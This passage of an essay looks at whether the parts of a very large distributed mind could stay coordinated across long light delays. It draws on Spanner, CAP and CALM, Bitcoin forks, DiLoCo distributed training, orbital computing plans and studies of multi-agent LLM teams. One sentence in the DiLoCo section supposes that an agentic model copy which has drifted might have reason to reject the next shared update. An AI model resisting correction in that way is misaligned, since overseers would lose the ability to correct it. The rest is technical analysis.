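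During a partition Spanner gives up availability, because a side without a majority cannot commit changes. Google argues in *Spanner, TrueTime and the CAP Theorem* that the database is both consistent and highly available without contradicting the theorem. This seems right, since the theorem concerns total availability, and high availability is less than that. Google advertises 99.999 percent availability for its multi-region databases, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year.

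CAP doesn't cover what happens when the network works but is slow. The database researcher Daniel Abadi pointed out in 2012 that a system with several copies of its data must then choose between consistency and speed. It can answer at once from the nearest copy, which may be out of date, or wait to check with the others. This choice matters more for a very large mind than CAP does, because light delay, unlike a partition, is permanent. A processor that has no time to wait for a reply from the other side of the Earth faces the same choice every time it acts as it would during a partition.

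In 1990, Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses proved a limit on what separate machines can know about each other's knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Suppose a machine in New York asks one in Tokyo to switch to a new data format at noon, over a link that may lose messages. Tokyo agrees, but cannot tell whether its reply arrived. If New York confirms, it has the same problem, as does the sender of every further message. Halpern and Moses showed that common knowledge can be impossible to reach even when every message arrives, if the arrival times are uncertain.

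This prevents machines from acting on fresh news at exactly the same time, but they can still carry out a planned action together, to within the error of their clocks. Spanner changes the layout of its tables by scheduling the change for a future time, and thousands of servers switch over as their clocks reach it. A swarm light-hours across could do the same if it planned far enough ahead.

### Work that needs no vote

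A large mind could avoid much of this coordination, because many tasks don't need it. *Keeping CALM* (Joseph Hellerstein and Peter Alvaro, 2019) explains the CALM theorem, which states that separate machines can reach consistent results without coordinating if and only if the task is monotone. In a monotone task, new information can add to earlier conclusions but never overturn them. The original proof covered only queries in Datalog, a logic-based database language. *Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) extends the criterion to any task that can be set out as a table of inputs and permitted outputs, and derives the CAP theorem from it.

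In Hellerstein's example, three voters choose between two candidates, *a* and *b*, and the ballots arrive one at a time. Once two ballots for *a* have arrived, an official can announce that *a* has won, because the third cannot change the result. After one ballot for each candidate, the official can announce that nobody has a majority yet, but closing the polls then would rule out a result that is still possible. Hellerstein calls such an irrevocable decision a commitment, and machines need to coordinate to make one.

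Similarly, whoever finds the hiker in the four-valley search can report it at once, but nobody on the rescue team can say that the valleys are empty until all four searchers have reported. A mind that searched for a proof in a million places would have to consult them all before concluding that none had turned up, or when choosing between two plans that could not both go ahead. Hellerstein also shows how to confine coordination to an early stage, so that later stages need none. In a system like Spanner, the vote fixes the order of changes, and the copies then only have to apply them.

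Conflict-free replicated data types (CRDTs) let copies of a record change separately and combine later. Suppose Earth and Mars keep a joint count of the supply ships they have built. Each planet's copy holds two numbers, one for Earth's ships and one for Mars's, and each planet increases only its own number. Both copies start at (10, 4). The link then fails for a month, in which Earth builds five ships and Mars builds three, so Earth's copy becomes (15, 4) and Mars's becomes (10, 7). When the link returns, each copy takes the larger value in each position, which gives (15, 7), or 22 ships. The result is the same if messages arrive in a different order or more than once.

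This works less well for things that can run out. If two planets share an account holding $100 and each spends $80 while out of contact, their records will still merge, but the account will be $60 in debt. Giving each planet $50 in advance could prevent this, but they would no longer control the money jointly. Bitcoin uses a looser form of agreement that lets conflicting records arise and discards one of them afterwards.

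### Why these are limits on records

Spanner keeps shared state and has central control over the record, since one procedure decides what goes in and in what order. Its users can rely on the same record and still have conflicting goals. For example, its first customer was Google's advertising system, which serves businesses that compete for the same buyers.

None of these theorems depends on the machines' goals. In the FLP proof, the machines have no preference between 0 and 1, but they still cannot guarantee a decision. In the CAP proof, both sides of the partition may have the same goals, but one side is out of date, and a message can correct it once the link returns without changing its goals. CAP and FLP are therefore not evidence that the parts of a very large mind would develop different goals.

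The theorems would apply to goals that the parts stored in a shared record and sometimes revised. If a mind's centre on Earth changed its aims, its parts on Mars would follow the old ones for 3 to 22 minutes. If the parts on both planets made incompatible revisions at the same time, they would have to drop one before they had common goals again.

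## Bitcoin, a worldwide ledger that splits and rejoins

Bitcoin, a digital currency launched in 2009, works without the fixed list of voters that Spanner's majority votes require. Its ledger records every payment, and anyone can run a machine (a node) that keeps a full copy and checks new entries. The Clark Moody Dashboard, a website of live Bitcoin statistics, shows about 22,000 nodes that others can reach. The nodes still end up with the same history of payments, even though nobody is in charge of them, most of their owners have never met, and some would presumably steal if they could.

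### How the nodes agree

News of a payment spreads from node to node, and each node provisionally adds it to its own copy of the ledger. If someone spends the same coins twice, some nodes will receive one payment first and some the other, so their copies will differ. To settle the order, all the nodes regularly adopt one participant's version, called a block. Each block is a batch of several thousand payments that also refers to the block before it, so the blocks form a chain.

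Miners compete to produce the blocks, and the successful miner earns newly created coins. A miner's computer combines the block with an arbitrary number, scrambles the result with a standard function, and succeeds if the output falls below a target. Miners can find a number that works only by trial and error, but any node can check one immediately. Every 2,016 blocks, or about two weeks, the software adjusts the target so that miners collectively find a block about every ten minutes.

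Sometimes two miners find rival blocks at nearly the same time. Each node keeps the block that reached it first, and miners build on whichever one they have. Eventually someone extends one branch before anyone extends the other. The longer branch now contains more work, meaning more trials, and every node that receives it switches over. Decker and Wattenhofer (2013) pointed out in *Information Propagation in the Bitcoin Network* that Bitcoin therefore never commits a payment for good, since a chain with more work could always replace the current one. Cautious merchants wait for about six blocks, which takes roughly an hour.

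Most nodes never detect a split, because a node doesn't pass on a block that conflicts with one it already has. Only nodes on the border between the two sides receive both blocks.

### The chance of a split

A split begins when a miner who has not yet received the latest block finds a rival to it. The search is random, so the chance of success in any one second is about 1/600, no matter how long the miners have been trying. The chance that nobody finds a rival during a delay of *d* seconds is (1 − 1/600)^*d*, which is very nearly e^(−*d*/600). Hence:

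chance of a split = 1 − e^(−delay/interval)

For a delay of 10 seconds, this gives 1 − e^(−1/60), or about 1.7 percent. The delay between Earth and Mars can reach 20 minutes, twice the interval, which raises the chance to 1 − e^(−2), or about 86 percent.

The formula assumes that every miner receives the block after the same delay, that no miner has a large share of the computing power, and that miners publish their blocks immediately. It does not predict how long a split will last.

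The assumption of equal delays matters a good deal for Mars, because miners on the same planet as a block's finder would hear of it within seconds. If each planet had half the computing power, only the other half could produce a rival while the news travelled, and the chance of a rival would fall to 63 percent. If Mars had a tenth of the power, about a quarter of all blocks would have a rival, but 83 percent of Martian blocks would. Most of those Martian blocks would lose, because the miners on Earth would extend their branch nine times as fast. Martian miners would earn much less for the same effort, so they would have good reason to move their machines to Earth.

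Something similar may happen on Earth, where most miners belong to pools that share their earnings. *Recovering pre-2015 Bitcoin stale blocks from merged-mined chains* (2026) cites an estimate by Antoine Poinsot that a pool with 1 percent of the computing power loses blocks about twice as often as one with 30 percent. Nobody has yet confirmed this on the real network, partly because early records of discarded blocks are incomplete.

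### Measured delays and splits

In 2012 Decker and Wattenhofer connected to a large sample of nodes and followed 10,000 blocks. A new block took a median of 6.5 seconds and a mean of 12.6 seconds to reach a node, and 5 percent of nodes still didn't have it after 40 seconds. They counted 169 splits, equal to 1.69 percent of the blocks. A model much like the formula above, but using the full spread of delays, predicted 1.78 percent.

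They then shortened the delays by linking about 3,000 nodes to a hub that passed blocks on quickly. Over another 10,000 blocks, the rate of splits fell to 0.78 percent. This is stronger evidence than the match with the model, because they changed the suspected cause and the effect changed with it. However, other things on the network may also have changed in the months between the two tests.

Those figures are out of date. Barucca, Campajola and Xu (2026), in *How the interplay between power concentration, competition, and propagation*, report that a block takes about 2 seconds to reach 90 percent of nodes and that the recent rate of splits is about 0.1 percent, or roughly one a week. The formula would give 0.3 percent for a 2-second delay. Barucca and colleagues suggest that miners are better connected than most nodes, which may explain the lower rate, and add that volunteers' records of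 discarded blocks inevitably miss some.

On 23 March 2026 two rival branches each reached two blocks before a third block made one of them longer. *Two block reorg at height 941880* (b10c, 2026) compares the logs of fifteen monitoring nodes. Ten had received the winning branch within six minutes of the first rival block, and the other five within about fifteen. The payments in the discarded blocks went back into the queue, according to TokenPost (2026).

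Participants in b10c's discussion disagreed about the cause. One accused Foundry, the winning pool, of holding blocks back to waste its rivals' work. But another participant's monitor had received notice of Foundry's first block from 36 nodes, about three seconds after the rival block. An honest near-tie would look much the same, since nodes don't pass on the later block. However, Foundry's second block did not appear in any posted log until the third ended the race, so the cause remains unsettled.

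### Slowing the ledger down

A longer interval between blocks makes splits rarer because news of each block has more time to arrive before anyone finds the next. The chance of a split depends only on the ratio of delay to interval, so a ledger can span any distance if its blocks are infrequent enough. To keep the chance at 1.7 percent, the interval must be 60 times the delay. The table includes only light delay.

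| Where the miners are | Light delay | Chance of a split with 10-minute blocks | Interval that keeps it at 1.7 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth and Moon | 1.3 seconds | 0.2 percent | 78 seconds |
| Earth and Mars at their closest | 3.1 minutes | 27 percent | 3.1 hours |
| Earth and Mars near their furthest | 20 minutes | 86 percent | 20 hours |
| Swarm at 100 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, around a faint black hole | 28 hours | nearly 100 percent | 70 days |
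| Swarm one parsec from a bright black hole | 6.5 years | nearly 100 percent | 390 years |

With a block every 20 hours, a merchant who waits for six blocks would wait five days. At about 4,100 payments a block, the present average, the two planets together could make only about 200 payments an hour. Larger blocks would raise that number but would not shorten the wait. Even today's ten-minute interval between blocks would feel like 19 years to a mind running at a million times human speed.

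Spanner's method would be much faster here, since a vote between the Earth and Mars takes one round trip, or at most 45 minutes. Bitcoin's advantage is that it keeps working during a partition. If the link failed for a month, nodes on both planets would keep adding blocks, whereas with Spanner any side without a majority would have to stop. But when the link returned, the planet with less computing power would lose its month of blocks. The payments in those blocks could go back into the queue, except those that conflicted with the other planet's history or spent coins that miners had earned in the lost blocks.

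### Two splits that delay did not cause

Late on 11 March 2013, Bitcoin split for about six hours. Developers had recently released version 0.8 of the software, which used a new database, and a miner running it produced an unusually large block. Nodes with the new version accepted the block, but many with older versions rejected it because their database could lock only a limited number of entries at once. Nobody had meant this limit to be one of Bitcoin's rules.

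The rule that the most work wins could not end the split, because nodes apply it only to chains they consider valid. The older nodes would have rejected the chain with the large block however long it grew, and it was growing faster because about 60 percent of the computing power was on the new version. But the new version accepted either chain, so the developers persuaded two large mining pools to go back to the old version. The chain without the large block then overtook the other, and the remaining nodes switched to it. The pools lost the rewards from their discarded blocks, and one user had spent about $10,000 worth of coins twice.

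In 2013 the two groups of nodes lost their shared state, but nearly everyone still wanted a single ledger, and they could discuss the problem in an online chat. By 2017 users no longer shared that goal. They had argued for years about how many payments a block should hold. Some wanted larger blocks to keep fees low, while others wanted small ones so that ordinary people could still afford to run a node. On 1 August 2017 the supporters of larger blocks raised the limit from 1 megabyte to 8, and required their first block to exceed the old limit so that the two chains would separate. Their version, Bitcoin Cash, is still separate nine years later. Anyone can download both ledgers, and news passes between the two camps in seconds, so better communication would not reunite them.

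A smaller group left in August 2026, after a dispute about storing data other than payments in the ledger. According to *Bitcoin-Spaltung durch BIP-110 friert nach zwei Blöcken ein* (2026), an article on the Swiss news site CVJ.ch, only 2.53 percent of blocks had signalled support for the group's proposal, and its chain stalled after two blocks. A breakaway chain inherits the old target, which is set for the computing power of the whole network. The main pool behind this chain was soon using about an eight-hundredth of that power on it, enough for a block every five or six days. At that rate, the target would not have adjusted for some 30 years. Bitcoin Cash had avoided this problem with a rule that made its puzzle easier when blocks came too slowly.

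The group had restarted its chain with a different puzzle by the end of August, according to CryptoPotato's *Ripple CTO Emeritus*. David Schwartz, a software architect who helped design a rival ledger, called this an attack on Bitcoin by people who refused to accept losing. A supporter of the group replied that nobody had to follow it.

Splits caused by delay have been far more common and have left no lasting division. *Recovering pre-2015 Bitcoin stale blocks from merged-mined chains* reports 1,089 blocks from abandoned branches, all found in the archive of just one other ledger. But delays on Earth have always been short compared with the ten minutes or so between Bitcoin blocks. We can therefore infer little from this record about a network where delays are longer than the time between blocks, and where people on each side might build on their own version for days before learning which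 version had lost.

### A ledger held together by payment

A miner's reward is worth something only if other people accept the chain that contains it, so miners have good reason to stay on the chain they expect everyone else to use. *Blockchain consensus mechanisms and fragmentation* (Eidan, Frost and colleagues, 2026) describes this as aligning private rewards with the public good of a coherent ledger. The miners need no other common goal, and they compete for every block. They share a record of the past, but nobody tells them what to do, and in this respect Bitcoin is more like a market than a mind.

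A mind whose parts shared the same goals would have little use for mining. Bitcoin needs it because one person could pose as a thousand voters and swing a simple vote. The parts of a single mind could keep a list of members and vote as Spanner's copies do. If they needed rewards to keep the same record, they would already have lost their shared goals, though the rewards might still hold them together.

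Rewarding the parts of a mind for good decisions would be harder. Any node can quickly check whether a block follows the rules, but one part of a mind might have no easy way to check whether a distant part's plan was wise. Payment also doesn't stop people from leaving if they want something else from the system. Eidan and colleagues observe that users have spread over many separate ledgers, which balance speed, security and openness to new participants differently. Letting more machines check each block makes a ledger harder to control but slower, and no single balance suits everyone.

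Payment does not protect against a group with enough computing power to impose its own version of the transaction history. If messages arrived instantly, such a group would need more than half of the total. Decker and Wattenhofer calculated that the network delays of 2012 wasted enough of the other miners' work to lower that threshold to 49.1 percent. The longer delays between Earth and Mars would waste more work and lower the threshold further, so a minority with all its machines in one place could overrule a majority spread across both planets.

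## Training one AI model across distant sites and in orbit

Spanner and Bitcoin only keep records, but a mind also has to learn. AI engineers have begun to train single models across distant sites, where each copy of a model learns things the others have not yet learned.

A language model uses a long list of numbers, called parameters, to predict the next word of a text. Training adjusts these parameters in small steps. In each step, a computer runs the model on a batch of text, works out which change to each parameter would have reduced the model's errors, and makes that change. To process text faster, engineers usually put identical copies of the model on many groups of chips and give each group a different batch. In each step, the groups average their proposed changes and all apply the average, so the copies stay identical.

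This keeps shared state in the strictest sense, but it takes a lot of communication. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) puts the usual interval between exchanges at a few hundred milliseconds. Every group also has to wait for the slowest one, and a single broken chip can stop them all.

### How DiLoCo works

Douillard and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, let each site train alone for much longer. Their method, DiLoCo (short for Distributed Low-Communication), repeats these steps:

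1. A server sends the same parameters to every site.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the text, typically for 500 steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each site works out how far every parameter has moved and sends these changes to the server.
4. The server averages the changes from all the sites.
5. The server uses the average to update the shared parameters, and the next round begins.

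With *k* sites, the average in step 4 is

average change = (1/*k*) × Σ (site's parameters − shared parameters)

Suppose a parameter starts at 2.0 and two sites move it to 2.4 and 2.2. The average change is 0.3, so plain averaging would set the parameter to 2.3. Douillard and colleagues found that plain averaging worked poorly. Their server adds momentum, which carries over part of the change from earlier rounds. A parameter that has been rising for several rounds therefore goes up by more than the latest average change.

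In the main test, eight sites trained a model of 150 million parameters for 128 rounds of 500 steps. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02 (perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better). Ordinary training with the same amount of text and computing reached 15.30, although it exchanged data 500 times as often. A single copy trained on the same amount of text in eight times as many steps reached 14.72, but took much longer.

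### When distance starts to matter

A model of 100 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 200 gigabytes. Sending it over a 100-gigabit-per-second link takes 16 seconds. If a training step takes 10 seconds and two sites exchange their parameters after every step, training takes 2.6 times as long as it would without the exchanges. If they exchange every 500 steps, each exchange adds 16 seconds to 5,000 seconds of training, an increase of only 0.3 percent.

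Light in optical fibre takes about 0.1 seconds to travel halfway round the Earth, which hardly matters next to the 16 seconds. On a planet, bandwidth therefore limits this kind of training much more than light delay does. The table is based on the assumptions that both sites send their parameters at the same moment and wait for the other's to arrive, and that they have a 100-gigabit link everywhere, which is far faster than any current link to Mars.

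| Where the two sites are | Time for one exchange | Training time with an exchange after every step | Time added by an exchange every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite sides of the Earth | 16 seconds | 2.6 times as long | 0.3 percent |
| Earth and Moon | 17 seconds | 2.7 times as long | 0.3 percent |
| Earth and Mars at their closest | 3.4 minutes | 21 times as long | 4 percent |
| Earth and Mars at their furthest | 23 minutes | 138 times as long | 27 percent |

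These figures depend on the 10-second step. If a future machine took a step every 10 microseconds, it would finish 500 steps in 5 milliseconds, and light would take 13 times as long to reach the other side of the planet. Its sites would have to train alone for many thousands of steps at a time or spend most of their time waiting. Douillard and colleagues tested gaps of up to 2,000 steps between exchanges. Perplexity rose slowly as the gaps grew, and was 2.9 percent higher with an exchange every 1,000 steps than every 50.

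### Training without waiting

DiLoCo's sites still stop at the end of each round until all of them have sent their updates. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) introduced a version that sends the model's parameters in pieces while training continues. This lowers the peak load on the network, but the sites still have to stay synchronised.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, drops that requirement. The team compares ordinary training to a database that gives up availability to stay consistent, as in the CAP theorem, and chooses to give up consistency instead. Each site trains at its own speed without waiting for the others, so the copies of the model never all have to match at once. A central program collects one piece of the model at a time from whichever sites are ready and averages the versions, giving more weight to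 sites that have processed more text. It then sends back the merged piece, which replaces the local version. A site that breaks down is left out of the average until it recovers.

The team simulated a system of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, so a chip failed more than once a minute. The system spent 88 percent of its time on useful work when it was split into eight independent sites, compared with 58 percent for ordinary training, even when ordinary training could continue without the broken chips. Models of 5 billion parameters trained under these conditions averaged 69.8 on text tests with the eight sites and 69.7 with ordinary training.

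*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google also used the method to train a model of 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. At those speeds, sending a full copy of the model at 16 bits would take between 38 and 96 seconds. According to the paper, the run was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronised training. This is good evidence that a single model can be trained at several distant sites at once, although all the sites were in one country and Google both developed the method and reported the result.

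Even the central program may be unnecessary. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* replaces exact synchronisation with "gossip", in which copies of the model mix their parameters with one another until the parameters are roughly the same. On models of up to a billion parameters, training progress was comparable to DiLoCo's.

### How far the copies drift apart

Averaging the parameters of two neural networks doesn't usually work, because networks that start from different random parameters can store the same skill in different places. If the fifth unit in one network does the same job as the ninth in the other, averaging mixes each of them with a unit that does something else. DiLoCo's copies avoid this because they all start each round from the same parameters and stay close enough that their average is also a good model.

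The sites' models can nevertheless change in quite different directions. Douillard and colleagues sorted their text into clusters by content and gave each site a different cluster. As they added sites, the average of the sites' changes shrank in proportion to the square root of the number of sites, as happens when the individual changes are largely unrelated. If two people start together and one walks a kilometre north while the other walks a kilometre east, the point midway between them is only about 0.7 kilometres from the start. With eight sites, the average would be about a third as large as each site's own change.

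Giving each site different text slowed training at first, compared with giving every site a random sample of all the text, but did the merged model no lasting harm. Its final perplexity was 15.02, compared with 15.08 for random samples. Douillard and colleagues were surprised to find that changes from different sites resembled each other more when the gaps between exchanges were longer. They suggest that the random effects of particular batches cancel out over a long run, leaving the general direction that all the copies share. They tested gaps of only up to 1,000 steps, so this is no reason to think that copies left alone indefinitely would converge.

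Missed exchanges did little damage. Perplexity rose by only 2.1 percent when each site had a 50 percent chance of failing to report in any round and continued training from its own parameters whenever it missed one.

Other results are less favourable. Douillard and colleagues cite an earlier image-recognition study by Ortiz and colleagues in which a similar method got worse with 16 or more copies. Douillard's group saw no comparable decline with up to 64 copies of a language model, but little gain beyond eight. In *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025), Acker, Becker and colleagues trained a small language model with their own variant. According to the Decoupled DiLoCo team, it turned out worse than a model trained the ordinary way. Further training on specific tasks did not close the gap. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) argues more generally that reducing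 communication makes the merge worse.

Decoupled DiLoCo also describes a test in which merging too few copies at a time made the model worse. Eight sites trained the model using two generations of chips, some noticeably slower than others. When the central program waited for all eight sites, the model averaged 37.6 on tests with images. When it merged as soon as any one site was ready, the score fell to 25.7. Waiting slightly longer, until several sites were ready, brought the score back to 37.0 without leaving any chips idle. A merge therefore has to include enough copies to represent them all, and a very large mind that always acted on the first report it received might learn badly for the same reason.

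### Computing in orbit

Some companies want to put the chips in orbit, where sunlight is nearly constant. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's plan, Project Suncatcher. Solar-powered satellites would carry TPUs, Google's AI chips, and exchange data by laser. In one example, 81 satellites fly at an altitude of 650 kilometres inside a circle of 1-kilometre radius, with neighbours 100 to 200 metres apart.

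The satellites fly so close together because their links need high bandwidth. A laser beam spreads out as it travels, so a receiver twice as far away collects a quarter of the light. SpaceX's Starlink satellites exchange about 100 gigabits per second over distances of up to 5,400 kilometres. Google wants each link to carry about 10 terabits per second, a hundred times as much, using ordinary data-centre equipment, which needs a far stronger signal. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculate that a 10-centimetre telescope could do this at up to about 300 kilometres. The same opening has room for four separate beams at 1.25 kilometres and sixteen at 320 metres.

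At 10 terabits per second, the 200-gigabyte model from the earlier example would take 0.16 seconds to send, so an exchange after every 10-second step would add only 1.6 percent to the training time. Light crosses a tight cluster in about 7 microseconds, which adds almost no delay. Such a cluster could therefore train in the ordinary way and keep its copies identical. Satellites spread around the whole Earth and linked by lasers like Starlink's would face the same limits as the two sites with a 100-gigabit link, and would need something like DiLoCo. *Space AI Infrastructure* (2026) proposes both layouts, with tight formations as data centres and widely spaced satellites to serve nearby users and carry traffic.

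Google has so far tested the fast link only on a laboratory bench, where it carried 800 gigabits per second each way over a short distance. The company also put its chips in a proton beam to imitate radiation in orbit. The chips survived more than the dose expected over five years, but the radiation caused silent errors at a rate equivalent to about nine per chip per year in orbit. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think this error rate is probably acceptable for answering questions, but say the effect on training needs more study. In synchronised training, an undetected error could enter the average and reach every copy.

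Google's first test satellite, carrying four TPUs, launched on a SpaceX rocket on 1 October 2026 (Beals, *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit*, 2026). WXXI News' *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026) reports that the chips will answer simple queries using a small Google model, but only for 15 minutes at a time because the satellite cannot shed heat fast enough to run them for longer. Google has made contact with the satellite but had published no figures on the chips' performance when Techno-Science's *Google enviou seus chips de IA para a órbita* appeared. According to WXXI News, the company Starcloud had already launched a spacecraft with an Nvidia H100, a powerful data-centre chip, in November 2025 and used it to run a Google model. Each test uses only one satellite, so neither can show whether separate spacecraft could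 train one model together.

Everything larger is still a plan. Google intends to launch two satellites in 2027 to test the laser link between them. SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, says it expects to start deploying computing satellites as early as 2028. KALW's *Google's Project Suncatcher aims to put data centers in space* (2026) describes a proposal by SpaceX and Nvidia for a fleet of one million satellites. It also reports that an environmental group, in an objection to American regulators, said each would weigh four tonnes. If that is right, the fleet would weigh four million tonnes, and SpaceX's largest rocket, Starship, would need 20,000 launches to lift it, at the 200 tonnes per launch that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues assume. Beals, who leads Suncatcher, told WXXI News that he did not expect computing in orbit to be cheaper than on the ground within five years.

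### One learner or several

During a round of DiLoCo there are several learners, because each site updates its copy of the model using text that the others haven't trained on. Merging the copies restores only part of the state the sites shared. Each site still keeps its own running record of recent updates, which it uses to set the size of the next ones. Douillard and colleagues tried sharing these records too, but this tripled the traffic for little benefit.

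Over many rounds, the sites are better described as one learner. A site's learning lasts only if it survives the averaging across sites, and a site that has missed a few exchanges soon receives the shared parameters again. DiLoCo also keeps control central, because a single procedure governs every site and no site can reject an update.

The DiLoCo results bear on Bishop's worry that distant centres would change faster than messages could correct them. Training on different text for 500 steps sent the copies in largely unrelated directions, yet one exchange per round held them together, even when half the reports were lost. Different experience therefore need not split a mind if its parts merge often enough. But engineers gave all the copies the same objective, to predict text, and the copies only trained between merges. If they had been agents that could act and had a say in whether to accept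 the next update, a copy that had changed a lot might have had a reason to reject it.

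## Teams of AI agents built from the same model

Unlike DiLoCo's copies, which could only learn, AI agents can also act. An agent is a language model that reads its instructions, then repeatedly uses a tool such as a web search or a code editor, reads the result and decides what to do next. Engineers often assign several copies of one model to the same job. These copies have the same parameters and task, so different origins cannot explain why they sometimes fail to work together.

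Even when agents built from the same model run in the same building, each works from its own context, which is the text of its instructions, actions and results so far. It learns what the others have done only from their messages or from files they all use. Messages are usually short summaries, so each agent misses much of what the others know, and faster signals would not change that.

### Four kinds of team

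Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- Independent agents work on the same task alone, and a program puts their answers together without comparing them.
- In a coordinated team, one agent divides up the work, checks the results and combines them.
- In a debating team, the agents are equals and discuss the task over several rounds until they settle on an answer.
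- A mixed team has a coordinator, but its members also exchange messages directly.

The teams had three working agents, plus a coordinator where the design included one. Kim and colleagues planned to test nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six tests in five arrangements, which would have made 270 combinations. Anthropic withdrew one model before they could run it on two of the tests, which left 260. Each team had the same total budget as a single agent, so it could not do better just by using more computation.

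The table shows the results for two of the tests. A turn is one round of reasoning and response.

| Arrangement | Average turns per task | Success at financial research | Success at crafting | Extra work caused by errors (single agent = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | 35% | 57% | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | 11.4 | 55% | 17% | 17.2 |
| Debating equals | 26.1 | 61% | 33% | 7.8 |
| One coordinator | 27.7 | 63% | 28% | 4.4 |
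| Mixture | 44.3 | 60% | 35% | 5.1 |

Financial research is easy to divide. One agent could read news and regulatory reports while another read company filings and a third studied the effects on the business. A single agent had to do these tasks one after another and covered less material.

The crafting test, set in the game Minecraft, is hard to divide among agents because each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, laid out the stone and crafted the wall. In a coordinated team, one agent researched the recipe, another checked an inventory that all of them could already see, and only the third agent's work was necessary. The budget was fixed, so every message between agents left less for reasoning.

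On the other four tests, teams did between 35 percent worse and 9 percent better than a single agent. Averaged over all six tests, they did 0.3 percent worse. The contrast between financial research and crafting fits the Dyson Minds workshop's advice to share out only work that divides easily.

### How errors spread

Errors spread most easily among independent agents, because their answers go into the final result unchecked. Coordinators check their agents' work, and debating agents challenge one another. Kim and colleagues analysed the text the agents produced to estimate the extra work that errors caused, and arrived at 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for coordinated ones.

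Kim and colleagues say that teams failed about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. Their average success rates imply a ratio of 1.18 for independent agents and close to 1 for the other teams. The 17-fold figure can't mean that independent agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers, because a single agent already failed at more than half the tasks.

Coordinators were particularly good at catching omissions, in which an agent overlooks something it has already established. The omission rate was 16 to 25 percent for single agents and 8 percent for coordinated teams. But communication created a new kind of error, where agents misread messages or clashed over who should do what. These errors occurred at a rate of 1.8 percent with one coordinator, 3.2 percent in debates and 12.4 percent in mixed teams, which had the most complicated rules.

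### Stronger models and larger teams

Kim and colleagues found that teams bring little benefit once a single agent succeeds at more than about 45 percent of the tasks. They call this their most robust result, and it held in 15 of 16 cases on two of the tests. If it is right, teams will add less as models improve.

The statistical support for the rule is weaker than the paper suggests. The rule requires that extra agents help less where a single agent already does well, but this pattern could be due to chance after a correction for having only six tests. The result that still holds after the correction, that teams do better on tests where single agents also do better, is less surprising.

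Kim and colleagues also tried three newer models on a web-research test. The best team raised the success rate from 45 to 48 percent with GPT-5.2, from 36 to 50 percent with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and from 34 to 48 percent with Gemini 3.0 Flash. Teams were still useful, though this was only one test and much stronger models have appeared since. Their formula for choosing the best arrangement was right for 87 percent of the combinations they had held back to check it, but it wrongly picked the mixed team for all three newer models.

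Larger teams need many more turns. Kim and colleagues fitted this formula to their averages:

turns = 2.72 × (number of agents + 0.5)^1.724

The formula predicts about 157 turns for a team of ten, more than 20 times as many as a single agent took. The researchers conclude that a fixed budget is spread too thinly beyond three or four agents. However, in their trials with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that agents building applications used the least text per agent in teams of about eight. These teams are tiny compared with the number of parts in a planet-sized mind, and extending the formula that far would be guesswork.

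### Conflicts, idle time and the limit on speed-up

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, studied agents by applying ideas that engineers developed for networks of computers. They gave programming jobs to teams of one to five copies of GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash. Each job had twenty subtasks. In some versions nearly all the subtasks were independent, while in others most of them depended on one another.

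Amdahl's law, a standard result about parallel computing, limits how much a team can gain:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*)

Here *p* is the share of the work that agents can do in parallel, and *n* is the number of agents. If *p* is 0.9, five agents can be at most 3.6 times as fast as one, and an unlimited number at most 10 times as fast. If *p* is 0.5, the limits are 1.7 and 2. So even if messages arrived instantly, a billion processors would be at most twice as fast as one on a problem where they could do only half the work in parallel.

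Mieczkowski and colleagues first assigned each agent its subtasks. As the law predicts, teams gained the most speed when the subtasks were independent and almost none when most of them had to be done in sequence. The median speed-up was 1.36. It fell to 0.88 when the agents had to choose their own subtasks, so a typical team was slower than one agent working alone.

Sometimes two agents edited a file at the same time and overwrote each other's changes. Others rewrote files that a teammate had written, or started on a function before anyone had written the functions it relied on. The median number of failed software tests was 19, compared with 4 when the researchers assigned the work. The agents also spent more rounds exchanging messages without completing anything, and occasionally they only encouraged each other.

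All of this happened even though the agents were working on the same job and had no conflicting goals. They lacked shared state, and nobody was in control. Locks like Spanner's would have stopped two agents from editing the same file at once, though one of them would have had to wait.

Fixed assignments had a drawback too, because a team had to wait for its slowest member. In a typical round, the slowest agent took 2.64 seconds longer than average. The gap was only 1.42 seconds in teams that chose their own work, where a faster agent could pick up whatever was unfinished. On chains of dependent subtasks, teams with fixed assignments processed 5.83 times as much text as a single agent but were only 1.13 times as fast.

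This experiment probably makes central control look better than it is. The researchers knew in advance which subtasks depended on which, and assigning the subtasks took none of the team's time. A coordinating agent has to work out those dependencies as it goes. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, which used real coordinators, coordinated teams succeeded 46.3 percent of the time and debating teams 47.7 percent.

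Coordinators may matter more in larger teams. Five agents that can all message one another have 10 possible links between them, but a thousand have nearly 500,000. A coordinator needs only one link to each agent, although every message then has to pass through it.

### Training agents to work together

Some of these drawbacks may arise because the agents have had no practice working in teams. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) points out that engineers often organise teams of agents with detailed written instructions. In Anthropic's Claude Research, for example, the instructions set up separate agents for searching and for citations, and fixed the number of agents to start.

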